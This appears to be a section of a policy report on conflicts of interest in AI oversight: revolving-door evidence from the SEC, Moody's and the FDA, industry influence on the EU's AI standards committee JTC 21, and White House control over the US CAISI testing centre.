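deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, found mostly the opposite among lawyers at the SEC. They followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 58% were still at the agency and 31% had gone to private law firms, which might represent the companies the SEC pursues.

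Almost all the cases ended in settlements, so winning was a poor measure of effort. deHaan and colleagues looked instead at the damages, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. In cases with damages, lawyers who later joined law firms had obtained more than other SEC lawyers. The groups did not differ on the other two measures.

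The difference was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Damages were 28% higher when the firm was in the top quarter for this specialisation than when it was in the middle, and criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were each about 7% more likely. These firms had the most to gain from lenient SEC lawyers, but they were also best placed to judge which lawyers were good.

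Enforcement was weaker on some measures, however, among lawyers who had worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, and later joined specialist firms. It was also weaker among lawyers whose new firms already employed many former SEC staff. In both situations, connections may be worth more than legal skill.

deHaan and colleagues could not see the cases that the SEC never brought. A lawyer could be lenient at that stage and still look tough in every case that reached court. An AI evaluator has the same opportunity when deciding which tests to propose.

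Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used a networking website to trace the careers of more than 35,000 bank regulators between 1988 and 2013. Regulators about to leave for the private sector tended to be tougher on the institutions they oversaw. Seru raised the possibility that banks hire the most capable regulators to weaken oversight, but thought they might just want good employees. Either way, the agency loses some of its strictest people without anyone having gone easy on a bank.

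### Both effects at one rating agency

*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) linked the careers of 245 analysts at Moody's to 24,406 ratings of mortgage securities and similar products from 2000 to 2009. More than a quarter of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank that underwrote deals rated by Moody's. Kempf measured each analyst's accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later corrected the analyst's ratings.

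An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products was 78% more likely to move to such a bank. Talent alone could explain this, so Kempf also compared analysts with their own earlier records. When their chances of a bank job rose by one standard deviation, their accuracy improved by 38% to 44%, which suggests that the prospect of leaving made them work harder.

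But analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's deals were also more likely to work for that bank later. Being optimistic in general didn't improve their chances of being hired by a bank. This makes sense if every bank values a reputation for accuracy but values only the favours it receives itself.

AI evaluators have fewer potential employers than Moody's analysts did, and those employers are the companies they test. The analysts' ratings were public, so any bank could see which analysts had been right. Much of an AI evaluator's best work is confidential, and often the developer being tested is the only potential employer that sees it. Both differences strengthen the incentive to please a particular company. However, a developer's own safety team might well prefer to hire the tester who found the worst flaw.

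### Assumptions from an earlier job

The evidence on past employers is thinner. In a smaller sample of 195 lawyer-case pairs, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and the rest. Emery and Faccio cite a 1979 study of the US communications regulator that linked commissioners' backgrounds in broadcasting to decisions that favoured the industry, but they also cite a 1986 study that found these backgrounds hardly mattered.

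These studies would miss an influence on what people think their job is. An article in ProMarket argues that SEC lawyers spend much of their time with defence lawyers, who are hostile to lawsuits by private investors, and almost none with the lawyers who bring them. An SEC lawyer could therefore be tough on a company in the agency's own case and still do little to help the investors suing it. Similarly, an AI evaluator may talk to engineers at the developer every day and never meet anyone harmed by the developer's product.

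Political scientists call this cultural capture, meaning that officials lean towards an industry because they share its assumptions, social networks or sense of who deserves respect. Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked about it in 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. In seven interviews, the experts said the industry's status gave it influence over US policy. The revolving door was not among the six channels of influence they named most often, and most did not think the industry had captured US AI policy. They were talking about policy in general, though, and testing bodies draw on a much smaller pool of people.

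### Moves, pay and shares in AI oversight

Some of the best-known people in AI oversight have worked for both overseers and AI companies. Before Paul Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024 to lead its technical work, he ran a research team at OpenAI and founded the non-profit where METR began. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, came from the White House and later joined Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist at UK AISI. These are ordinary career moves by people with rare skills, and they are not evidence of bias.

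Other staff come on loan. The political philosopher Rob Reich worked full time at the American institute from April 2024 to January 2025 while Stanford University paid his salary. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) explains that US law lets outside bodies, often universities or foundations, pay for people to become federal employees. Congress had never funded the institute, which ran on what Reich called "couch change" from the Commerce Department. The arrangement brings in experts whom an underfunded agency couldn't otherwise afford, but it also lets the funder influence which experts the agency gets.

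Low pay affects who applies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that UK AISI has attracted top technical staff even though it pays less than private employers. Suppose an institute pays a researcher £100,000 a year and a developer offers £300,000. A researcher who stays at the institute for three years gives up £600,000. People who accept this are likely to be early in their careers, strongly committed to the work, or already rich. If they got rich from shares in an AI company, low public pay has helped to recruit people with a large conflict of interest.

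A former employee who still has $1 million of a developer's shares would lose $50,000 if a bad report cut their value by 5%. The developer offered Calder's lead author the same amount in the hypothetical bribe, but here nobody has offered anything. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule from the AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 operating standard that requires evaluators to recuse themselves from an evaluation if they or an immediate family member directly hold shares in the company.

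As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the rule covers only the company under evaluation. Someone with shares in one developer could still test its closest competitor, and might gain from a harsh report. A wider rule would remove more of these conflicts, but it might leave a small team with nobody who knows how to do the test.

Governments also restrict what officials can do after they leave. According to Chicago Booth, some US federal employees must wait a year before taking certain jobs, and a lifetime ban prevents employees from representing a private party in a matter in which they previously represented the government ("switching sides"). British civil servants and EU officials need clearance for some jobs. Private evaluators have to write their own rules into contracts.

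Restrictions on lobbying still allow some indirect influence. BMJ Group's *Practice highlights “critical loophole” in the revolving door* reports that FDA ethics staff told two officials leaving for Moderna that they could still influence the agency indirectly. Both had worked on approvals of covid-19 vaccines. A former AI tester could likewise help a developer prepare for an institute's tests without contacting the institute. This help might make the model safer or only help it pass the tests.

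Emery and Faccio studied 12,869 companies and found that a company became more likely to win government contracts after hiring a senior figure who had left the relevant agency within the previous two years. Companies that had hired former officials were also more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and when they did, the price increases were 24% larger. The extra renegotiation was concentrated in simpler contracts, so it probably wasn't due to harder projects. Expertise could explain why these companies won more contracts, but a company can evidently also gain from a former official's knowledge at the government's expense, even if the official did nothing wrong while in office.

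### Fellowships and a common outlook

Many people who work for AI companies or their overseers meet before they start work at either. MATS, a research training programme based in Berkeley, pairs trainees with mentors from AI companies, state institutes and non-profits, and its graduates go on to work for all three. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has been one of its main funders. It has also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in US government offices. Anthropic runs its own fellowship for safety researchers.

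These programmes train people for a field that badly needs them, but they also give the future testers and builders of AI models the same teachers and often the same funder. Speaking at the AI safety group FAR.AI in Berkeley, Reich said it was "a good bet" that any such group had Open Philanthropy money.

In their September 2026 report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva found "much cultural or social entanglement" between many current evaluators and the employees of frontier companies. They warn that this could produce a "monoculture", which would weaken scrutiny. Kalkar and colleagues quote the finding and add that the two groups often share professional and social networks and think alike about the risks of AI.

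An earlier ethnography of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues supports this. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), it described a small, close-knit network that had its own jargon, relied heavily on trust and reputation, and had an outsized influence on policy.

A monoculture makes second opinions less valuable. If two evaluators each have a 30% chance of overlooking a danger, both will overlook it 9% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 30% of the time when they always make the same mistakes, so the second evaluator adds nothing. Shared tools, such as UK AISI's Inspect software, could have a similar effect, because a flaw in a widely used test could mislead many evaluators.

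People who think alike aren't necessarily lenient. Many AI safety researchers, inside companies and out, worry about catastrophes such as engineered pandemics or a loss of human control, and this could make them harsher judges of a new model. The more likely problem is neglect of other risks. Kalkar and colleagues complain that plans for independent verification concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglect everyday harms, for example from AI that screens job applicants. (They work for evaluation organisations themselves, and a wider remit could bring those organisations more work.)

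Embedded evaluators may have even more reason to see things as a developer does. Charnock and colleagues warn that close relationships with a developer's staff could lead evaluators to soften their findings. The METR staff at Anthropic need informal contact with its employees, but it is harder to write that a safety team's work is inadequate after sharing an office with them for three months.

### The case for hiring from AI companies

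The obvious defence of the revolving door is that hardly anyone else has the skills. Few people outside frontier developers have trained a frontier model or tried to make one hide its abilities. An institute that refused to hire these developers' former employees might miss dangers they would spot. It might also have to leave posts empty, as the European AI Office did in its first months, and an empty post does not protect the public from industry influence.

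People may also take a public job partly because it leads to a better-paid one. deHaan and colleagues point out that if the SEC closed the revolving door, it would probably have to pay more or accept weaker lawyers. Kempf's results suggest that the staff who remained might also put in less effort.

This is a good reason for overseers to hire some people from AI companies, but not to draw nearly all their staff from the same circle. Many people outside the industry have skills that Kalkar and colleagues say evaluation teams need, such as interviewing, data analysis, designing controlled experiments and knowing the setting in which people will use a system. A hospital pharmacist can see that a model's advice on doses is dangerous without ever having trained a model. Former company staff are hardest to replace in work on a model's internals or on a developer's own safeguards, where an evaluator's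 ties to the company also matter most.

### What a count would need to show

Staff moves between regulators and industry are easier to count than to interpret. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 FDA reviewers who had approved drugs for cancer and blood diseases between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 26 had left the agency, and 15 of those later worked or consulted for drug companies, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*. The true figure could be higher, because Bien and Prasad couldn't trace everyone's next job, as The Hospitalist notes.

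The FDA kept the documents on rejected drugs secret, so Bien and Prasad could identify reviewers only from approvals. Their count therefore establishes a structural risk, but it cannot be used to tell whether the reviewers who left had been lenient. Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the agency, replied that so many people check each decision that one reviewer could hardly slant it unnoticed.

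In *The Revolving Door In Health Care Regulation*, Kanter and Carpenter (2023) made a wider count, covering appointees to the US health department between 2004 and 2020. They found that more left for private industry (32%) than had come straight from it (15%).

A few prominent appointments can't do the same for AI oversight, and neither can Kalkar and colleagues' general statement that evaluators overlap heavily with company staff. A useful count would cover everyone who had worked at each institute or evaluator, from junior staff to directors, and list their previous and next employers. It would include the people who stayed, because otherwise nobody could tell whether those who left were unusual. It would also record who still held shares, which fellowship each person came through, if any, and who funded it.

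To test for leniency, researchers could compare how evaluators treated their future employer with how they treated other developers, as Cornaggia and colleagues did for credit analysts. They could also check each evaluation against what others later found out about the model, much as Kempf used Moody's corrections. They would need drafts and rejected test plans too, because an evaluator can be lenient by leaving something out.

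If an institute had 100 technical staff and lost 20 a year, half of them to AI companies, researchers would have only 50 cases to study after five years. Evaluators also work in teams, so it is hard to attribute a mild report to one person's career plans. Naming everyone who worked on each evaluation would make the research easier, but would also help a developer identify the testers whose findings it disliked.

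## Who writes the AI standards and tests

Evaluators who share an outlook may overlook the same risks. If people with that outlook also write the technical standards, any risks they overlook will be missing from the official definition of a good test. Standards committees are open to almost anyone with an interest in the subject, but participating requires time and money, and companies that sell AI have more of both than most of their critics.

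### From proposal to vote

A standard usually starts as a proposal from a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or BSI in Britain. But a harmonised standard, which supports an EU law, starts with a formal request from the European Commission.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks for standards on particular legal requirements | The Commission |
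| Drafting | Experts in a working group propose wording and argue about it | The group, by consensus |
| Enquiry | The draft goes out for public comment through the national bodies | Anyone may comment |
| Formal vote | The national bodies accept or reject the final text | The national bodies |
| Assessment | The Commission compares the text with the law and its own request | The Commission |

A text can go forward by consensus without unanimous support once no important group keeps up a serious objection. The convenor who leads the working group judges when that has happened. People who can attend every meeting therefore have an advantage over people who can object once and then have to return to their other work.

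Much of the influence on a standard comes early, because drafting often starts from a blank page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in this work for a long time, explained in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the closer a standard comes to a company's existing policy, the less the company has to change. *Bias baked in* is an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

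### What a seat costs

An expert joins a European committee through a national body, which charges a membership fee. The expert usually pays for travel and hotels as well. The time required is probably a larger burden than the money. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) called collecting members' views and taking part in the meetings "a full-time job". An expert at another non-profit waited nine months to get access to the documents. According to an officer on one national AI committee, about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the text.

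Suppose a seat on a standards committee costs €60,000 a year in staff time, fees and travel. A company that sells €500 million of AI products a year has good reason to pay if it expects favourable wording to save it 0.1% of sales, or €500,000. A charity with an income of €600,000 would have to spend a tenth of it on the seat. The charity may speak for two million people who would each gain 50 cents from stricter wording, or €1 million in total, but none of them has a reason to pay for a seat. The committee can treat the company and the charity alike and still end up with only the company as a member.

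A multinational can also join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions turned out to "all have the same line manager". This is an anecdote, but Camille Dornier, who followed the European committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen experts from different countries defend each other's comments on behalf of one company. In a consensus process, this can make one employer's view look like agreement among seven countries.

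### Why the European committee matters

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as AI used in schools, workplaces and courts. Providers have to manage risks, govern their data and allow for human oversight, but the Act gives little detail on how. For example, it requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but does not specify how much risk that is.

Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail of the EU AI Act's requirements. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply, which is known as the presumption of conformity. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show that its method is good enough. Most providers of high-risk systems can also assess their own compliance, so if a standard is weak, there may be no outside inspector to notice.

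CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021 to write AI standards. Earlier harmonised standards dealt mostly with product safety, such as whether a toy catches fire. According to the researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, the AI Act is the first law to also use them to protect fundamental rights. An engineer can measure how often a hiring system rejects women, but has no special authority to decide how large a gap the law should tolerate.

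### Counting JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they were members or whom other members identified as members. It added a few from conference profiles and similar pages. It found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks and 13 (9%) from civil society, leaving 29 in other categories.

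The sample is incomplete. The Commission said that more than 200 experts were involved, and if there were exactly 200, the true share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere between 39% and 68%, depending on where the 57 missing people work. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect that some kinds of experts would be more likely than others to mention the committee online. But consultants in particular may be, since they can benefit from advertising that they help to write the rules.

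JTC 21's own survey seems to contradict the count. The committee's inclusiveness group surveyed members in March 2025. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. In January 2025 it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

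Both counts could be right, depending on whether consultants count as industry. Company employees were only 38% of the 143 people, so industry would lose its majority if the consultants called themselves independent, even if the membership had not changed. Consultants do not have to disclose their clients, so either label is hard to defend. The survey results are on a platform that requires a login, so the public cannot check how many members replied or how the consultants were classified.

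Some national committees publish their membership lists, which support the campaigners' claims. Industry holds more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch AI committees, and only two of the 89 British members come from civil society. These committees matter because the national bodies vote on the standards, while the four organisations that the EU pays to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment cannot.

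The evidence for the report's claim that "Big Tech" sets the standards is weaker. More than half of the company employees on JTC 21 worked for European firms. Slightly under a quarter, about 13 people or 9% of the sample, worked for American ones. If American companies have influence beyond their numbers, it comes from how active they are. Microsoft staff regularly lead at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed on, but also helps to shape it. Microsoft also co-hosted a meeting of the full committee at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November.

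Others have influential positions too. An organisation for small businesses convenes the working group on risk management and quality management, ETUC leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. Some groups are short of people. In slides headed *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, James Davenport, who convenes the group on data and bias, asked for more input and wrote "help welcomed" next to the section on measuring bias. A shortage of volunteers leaves the work to the same people, even when nobody else is excluded.

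### An international standard that did not fit

JTC 21 can adopt standards from ISO and IEC, whose joint AI committee is SC 42. In January 2025 a Huawei executive chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia convened some of its working groups. At the time, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing were very similar to ISO/IEC ones. Six of the seven ISO/IEC standards with a named editor had an editor from a company.

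The hardest dispute concerned ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. An expert who worked on both committees said that American technology companies pushed hard for the EU to use it for the AI Act's quality management requirement. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard at SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject. The standard covers risk to an organisation, whereas the Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under the standard's definition, a company could weigh harm to the public against a lost business opportunity.

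This could have happened without anyone planning it. People who write management standards for organisations naturally think about the organisation's risks, and the same expert said that no one at SC 42 challenged the definition until the matter came up at JTC 21. Adopting the definition would still have favoured companies over the people the Act is meant to protect. The European Commission eventually ruled that 42001 was unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through it line by line to write a European standard. The argument took more than a year. Outside review worked in this case, but much depended on the reviewer, because the committee's procedures had allowed the unsuitable text to become the starting point.

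In the United States, a public agency, NIST, prepares some of the first drafts of AI standards. Its "zero draft" on testing AI systems could reduce the advantage of a company that brings its own policy to a standards committee. But a task group of NIST's consortium is working on the draft, and the members with staff to spare can contribute the most.

### Late standards and shorter procedures

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures their boards approved that October. A small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and any comments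 from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version.

CEN-CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary. It pointed out that the working groups would still see each draft and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. It also claimed that JTC 21 had the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, but the field is so new that there is little to compare it with.

The measures probably make the cost of a seat matter more. The experts who were already active could afford to take part, and public comment is the cheapest way for everyone else to do so. A comment that can only change the next version matters much less, because companies may follow the first version for years.

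The first AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, was approved in June 2026. ANEC's experts had contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). A week later, it was still the only one with legal effect. The drafts on cybersecurity and risk management had both gone to public enquiry in May, the cybersecurity draft more than eight months late by the dates in CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026).

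Companies that dislike the AI Act have gained from the delay. In May 2026 the EU postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* lists the missing standards among the official reasons. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large companies of slowing the work on purpose, but they offered no proof. The slow progress could also have more ordinary causes. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of detail, the scope and the way the standards fitted together. A committee of volunteers writing about something new could easily produce such problems.

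These standards do not cover the general-purpose models that frontier developers build. The Commission has not yet requested standards for those models and relies on the voluntary code of practice. Following the code does not give providers a presumption of conformity. Independent experts chaired the drafting of the code, but some workshops with the chairs were open only to model providers.

### Who decides what to test

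A company can also influence testing before any committee meets, by persuading people that some risks matter more than others. Sponsors of drug trials do something similar when they choose the research question.

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts about how industry influences US AI policy. The experts named agenda-setting most often, in 15 interviews. They also named direct advocacy in 13, influence through academic research in 10, control over information in nine, and influence through the media in seven.

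The interviewees described several ways a company can set the agenda. It can hold a workshop for officials on which harms are most important. It can keep attention on chatbots and image generators, so that officials think less about policing or military uses. It can also propose a convenient measure. One researcher complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated images as the main test of ethical AI, although it covers only a small part of the problem. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they know more than anyone else.

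These figures count opinions rather than cases of influence. The interviewers showed people a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, and they interviewed no one working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviews took place before the United States, Britain or the EU enforced any rules on such models. Because the study is early, its descriptions are more useful than its ranking.

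Several interviewees mentioned the developers' voluntary frameworks. Anthropic, for instance, defines in its own Responsible Scaling Policy which dangerous capabilities call for stronger safeguards. One expert said that announcing such frameworks essentially sets the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that this is not always harmful, and that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

A threshold has more force in a statute, where it helps determine which risks count. Anthropic proposed a bill with its own thresholds in October 2026. If a law required developers to test only for harms of at least $1 billion from a single incident, it would not cover a fault that cost a million people $500 each, or $500 million in total. The threshold also determines how much testing a developer has to do, so someone else should check it, even if the developer sincerely believes that the worst disasters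 should come first.

### What companies tell regulators

US agencies often invite the public to comment before they write rules or guidance, and they publish most of the replies. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used these comments to look for information capture, in which companies gain control over a decision by supplying more technical material than others can. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposals and requests about AI, used a language model to extract the sources cited in each one, and compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

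Businesses cited less than most other organisations. Comments from universities, civil society, governments and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own research, but when they did, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

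This is more consistent with the earlier interviews than it may seem. Only one expert had told Wei and colleagues that companies were overloading officials with information, while nine had complained that companies withheld it or shared it selectively. Counting citations can't reveal what a company leaves out. It can also miss a company's most persuasive material, because a developer can describe its own unpublished test results without citing anyone.

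The study also doesn't measure whether comments changed any rule. Tran and colleagues mention Love's work on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the comments agencies cited led to no change in the binding text. The study makes one suspected route of influence less plausible, but not the other ways companies reach officials, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress.

### The case for industry participation

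The European Commission argues, convincingly, that companies have to be on these committees because the work needs their technical knowledge and because they are the main users of the resulting standards. Engineers who build AI systems are the most likely to notice when a standard requires a test that no laboratory can carry out, and such a requirement would protect nobody. The Commission's own expert groups require members to have no conflict of interest. If JTC 21 had the same rule, every provider of AI systems would have to leave.

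Companies also disagree with one another. A medical device maker that buys AI from a large developer may want the developer to disclose more about the system, and a small European firm gains little from a standard designed for global companies. A committee with many companies on it can therefore be more balanced than the number of industry seats suggests, so long as the companies have different interests and their representatives have different line managers.

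None of this requires members to be anonymous. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct bars participants from revealing other attendees' identities or employers without consent, and the online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission says that releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests because they sell standards. That may justify protecting drafts, but a list of employers seems unlikely to reduce sales.

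### A committee with no single donor

Thompson's three-part test is harder to apply to JTC 21 than to an evaluator with one powerful developer. JTC 21 does receive an institutional gain, because it could not write standards without experts whose employers pay for their time. But the employers get more than access in return, because their staff write the text. An engineer who drafts a clause acts as both contributor and official, and the same work helps the committee and gives the company its advantage.

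The connection between the two is also looser. JTC 21 would carry on if Microsoft left, so it has little reason to please Microsoft in particular, but it could hardly carry on if every company left. The FDA similarly depends on the drug industry as a whole but not on any one applicant. The tendency in Thompson's test comes from the cost of attending, which gradually removes people with other interests from a procedure meant to balance competing interests.

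Lessig's definition covers only part of this. It fits a company that uses its influence strategically by sending staff through seven national bodies, but not a charity that stays away because it can't afford the trip, since no one's strategy keeps it out. The EU has also left technical detail to standards bodies since 1985, so their reliance on industry is not a departure from its plan.

The make-up of the committee therefore creates a structural risk, even if its exact size is disputed. Nobody has shown any wrongdoing. In November 2026 the Ombudsman closed Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint, finding no maladministration and concluding that the Commission does review the substance of the standards before approving them (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026)).

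Researchers could find out whether the imbalance distorts the standards. For each proposed change to a draft, they would record who employed the person proposing it, whether it made the requirement stricter or weaker, and whether the committee accepted it. They could then see whether the committee accepted changes from companies more often than similar ones from others. They would need minutes, drafts and a list of employers. The European Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness, but did not order them to publish anything.

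## Oversight bodies that depend on the government of the day

The EU's standards committee depends on companies because so many of its experts work for them. A state testing institute can avoid this dependence by relying on public funding, but ministers can then cut its budget, dismiss its head, rewrite its remit or stop it from publishing.

Elected governments are supposed to have powers like these. Voters can't remove the head of a testing laboratory themselves, so they rely on being able to remove the ministers responsible for it. To do that sensibly, they need to know how the ministers' policies are working, which they learn partly from the laboratory. A minister who suppressed test results showing that a light-touch AI policy had left people in danger would be using power granted by voters to keep them from judging how well the minister had used it.

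### What CAISSI is for

Applying Lessig's idea of dependence corruption requires knowing whom a body is meant to depend on. For Congress, Lessig can find this in the Constitution. For CAISI, the only sources are documents that the executive branch wrote and can rewrite. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law sets out the body's present duties.

Under the mandate on NIST's website, the centre is to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" (SI stands for super intelligence). The focus on demonstrable risks could narrow the centre's work more than it seems to, because demonstrating a new kind of danger often requires testing. The goal of U.S. dominance gives the centre the same stake in the success of American companies as its parent, the Department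 of Commerce. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving the centre out of Commerce because the department's main mission is economic growth.

The mandate contains no guarantee of independence or public reports. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes the centre as "a research unit reporting directly to the NIST Director", although the Associated Press called it an independent division of the Commerce Department. The NIST director answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president.

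According to these documents, the centre is meant to depend on the president, so the dependence isn't corrupt in Lessig's sense. But that test is too easy to pass here, because the same party founded the centre and supplies it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that "super intelligence" would replace "artificial intelligence" as the official term, and the centre's careers page had the new name by the next day. An order requiring the centre to clear all findings with the president's advisers could take effect just as fast, and that dependence would then be intended too.

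It seems better to hold the centre to its public claims about what it offers. When NIST announced new testing agreements in May 2026, the centre's then director, Chris Fall, said that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential" and described the work as in the public interest. Someone who relies on that statement can accept ministers choosing what the centre measures, but not choosing the result.

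| Decision | Ordinary political control | Improper use of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| What to test | Ministers put cyberattacks ahead of persuasion | Ministers rule out a test because they expect a bad result |
| Who is in charge | They replace a director who manages badly or has a conflict of interest | They replace a director whose findings they disliked |
| When to publish | They delay a report until a company has fixed a security hole | They delay it until after an election |
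| What the report concludes | They read the evidence and disagree in public | They get the conclusion changed |

In the first three rows, the proper and improper decisions can look identical from outside because only the reasons differ. It therefore matters a great deal whether the government gives its reasons.

### The White House moves closer

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer notes that accounts of the removal blamed it partly on the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. The administration had earlier declared Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". One could reasonably object to putting someone fresh from a frontier developer in charge of testing that developer, but in August Representative Ro Khanna (2026)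 was still asking the Commerce Department to explain the decision. If the real reason was a grudge, political dependence had made the centre vulnerable to hostility towards a company, whereas critics of capture usually fear favouritism.

At about the same time, according to Reuters, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. NIST said in May that it had renegotiated the centre's earlier testing agreements with developers to match the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. Later that month the commerce department removed details of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation.

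The main restrictions came in June. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government their frontier models up to 30 days before release. The part that affects the centre most, summarised in a letter from Senator Ted Budd (2026), directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of AI models. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

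A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* adds that some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The centre was to keep testing models internally.

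Fall resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Khanna calls this a resignation in one part of his letter and, citing press reports, an ousting in another. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In October, Reuters relayed a report that the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In the Associated Press story that ABC News published on 8 November, two anonymous former officials described an informal request for the centre's officials to report to a White House office.

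The informality of the reporting line is a bigger problem than its closeness to the White House. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability needs three things: others can see what an official does, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. An informal reporting line weakens the first condition, on which the other two depend. If a finding became milder after a phone call, Congress would have no written order to ask about. A formal transfer to the White House, announced with reasons, would give the president at least as much control and would be easier to defend.

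Senior officials in the same government can also disagree. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. The White House replied that the two were working closely together. If they were not, staff who reported to one might annoy the other without meaning to.

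### What the centre stopped publishing

The Associated Press's report that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" is overstated. NIST (2026) released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, more than a month after the halt, and an assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, followed six days later. NIST's list of the centre's publications also includes new guidance on testing and incident handling.

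The public lacks results for named American models. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, some on models still unreleased. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written jointly with the British institute, shows how one-sided the published record can be. The testers had models attack a simulated company network, which took 32 steps to break completely. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models, which the report doesn't name in this comparison, reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, according to the report. There is no matching result for the American models because the testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their capabilities.

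Selective publication can mislead even if every report is accurate. Suppose a centre tests 30 American models and 10 Chinese ones, and finds a serious flaw in 40% of each group. If it publishes only the Chinese results, the public hears about four flawed Chinese models and none of the 12 flawed American ones. Drug companies create the same bias when they don't publish unfavourable trials.

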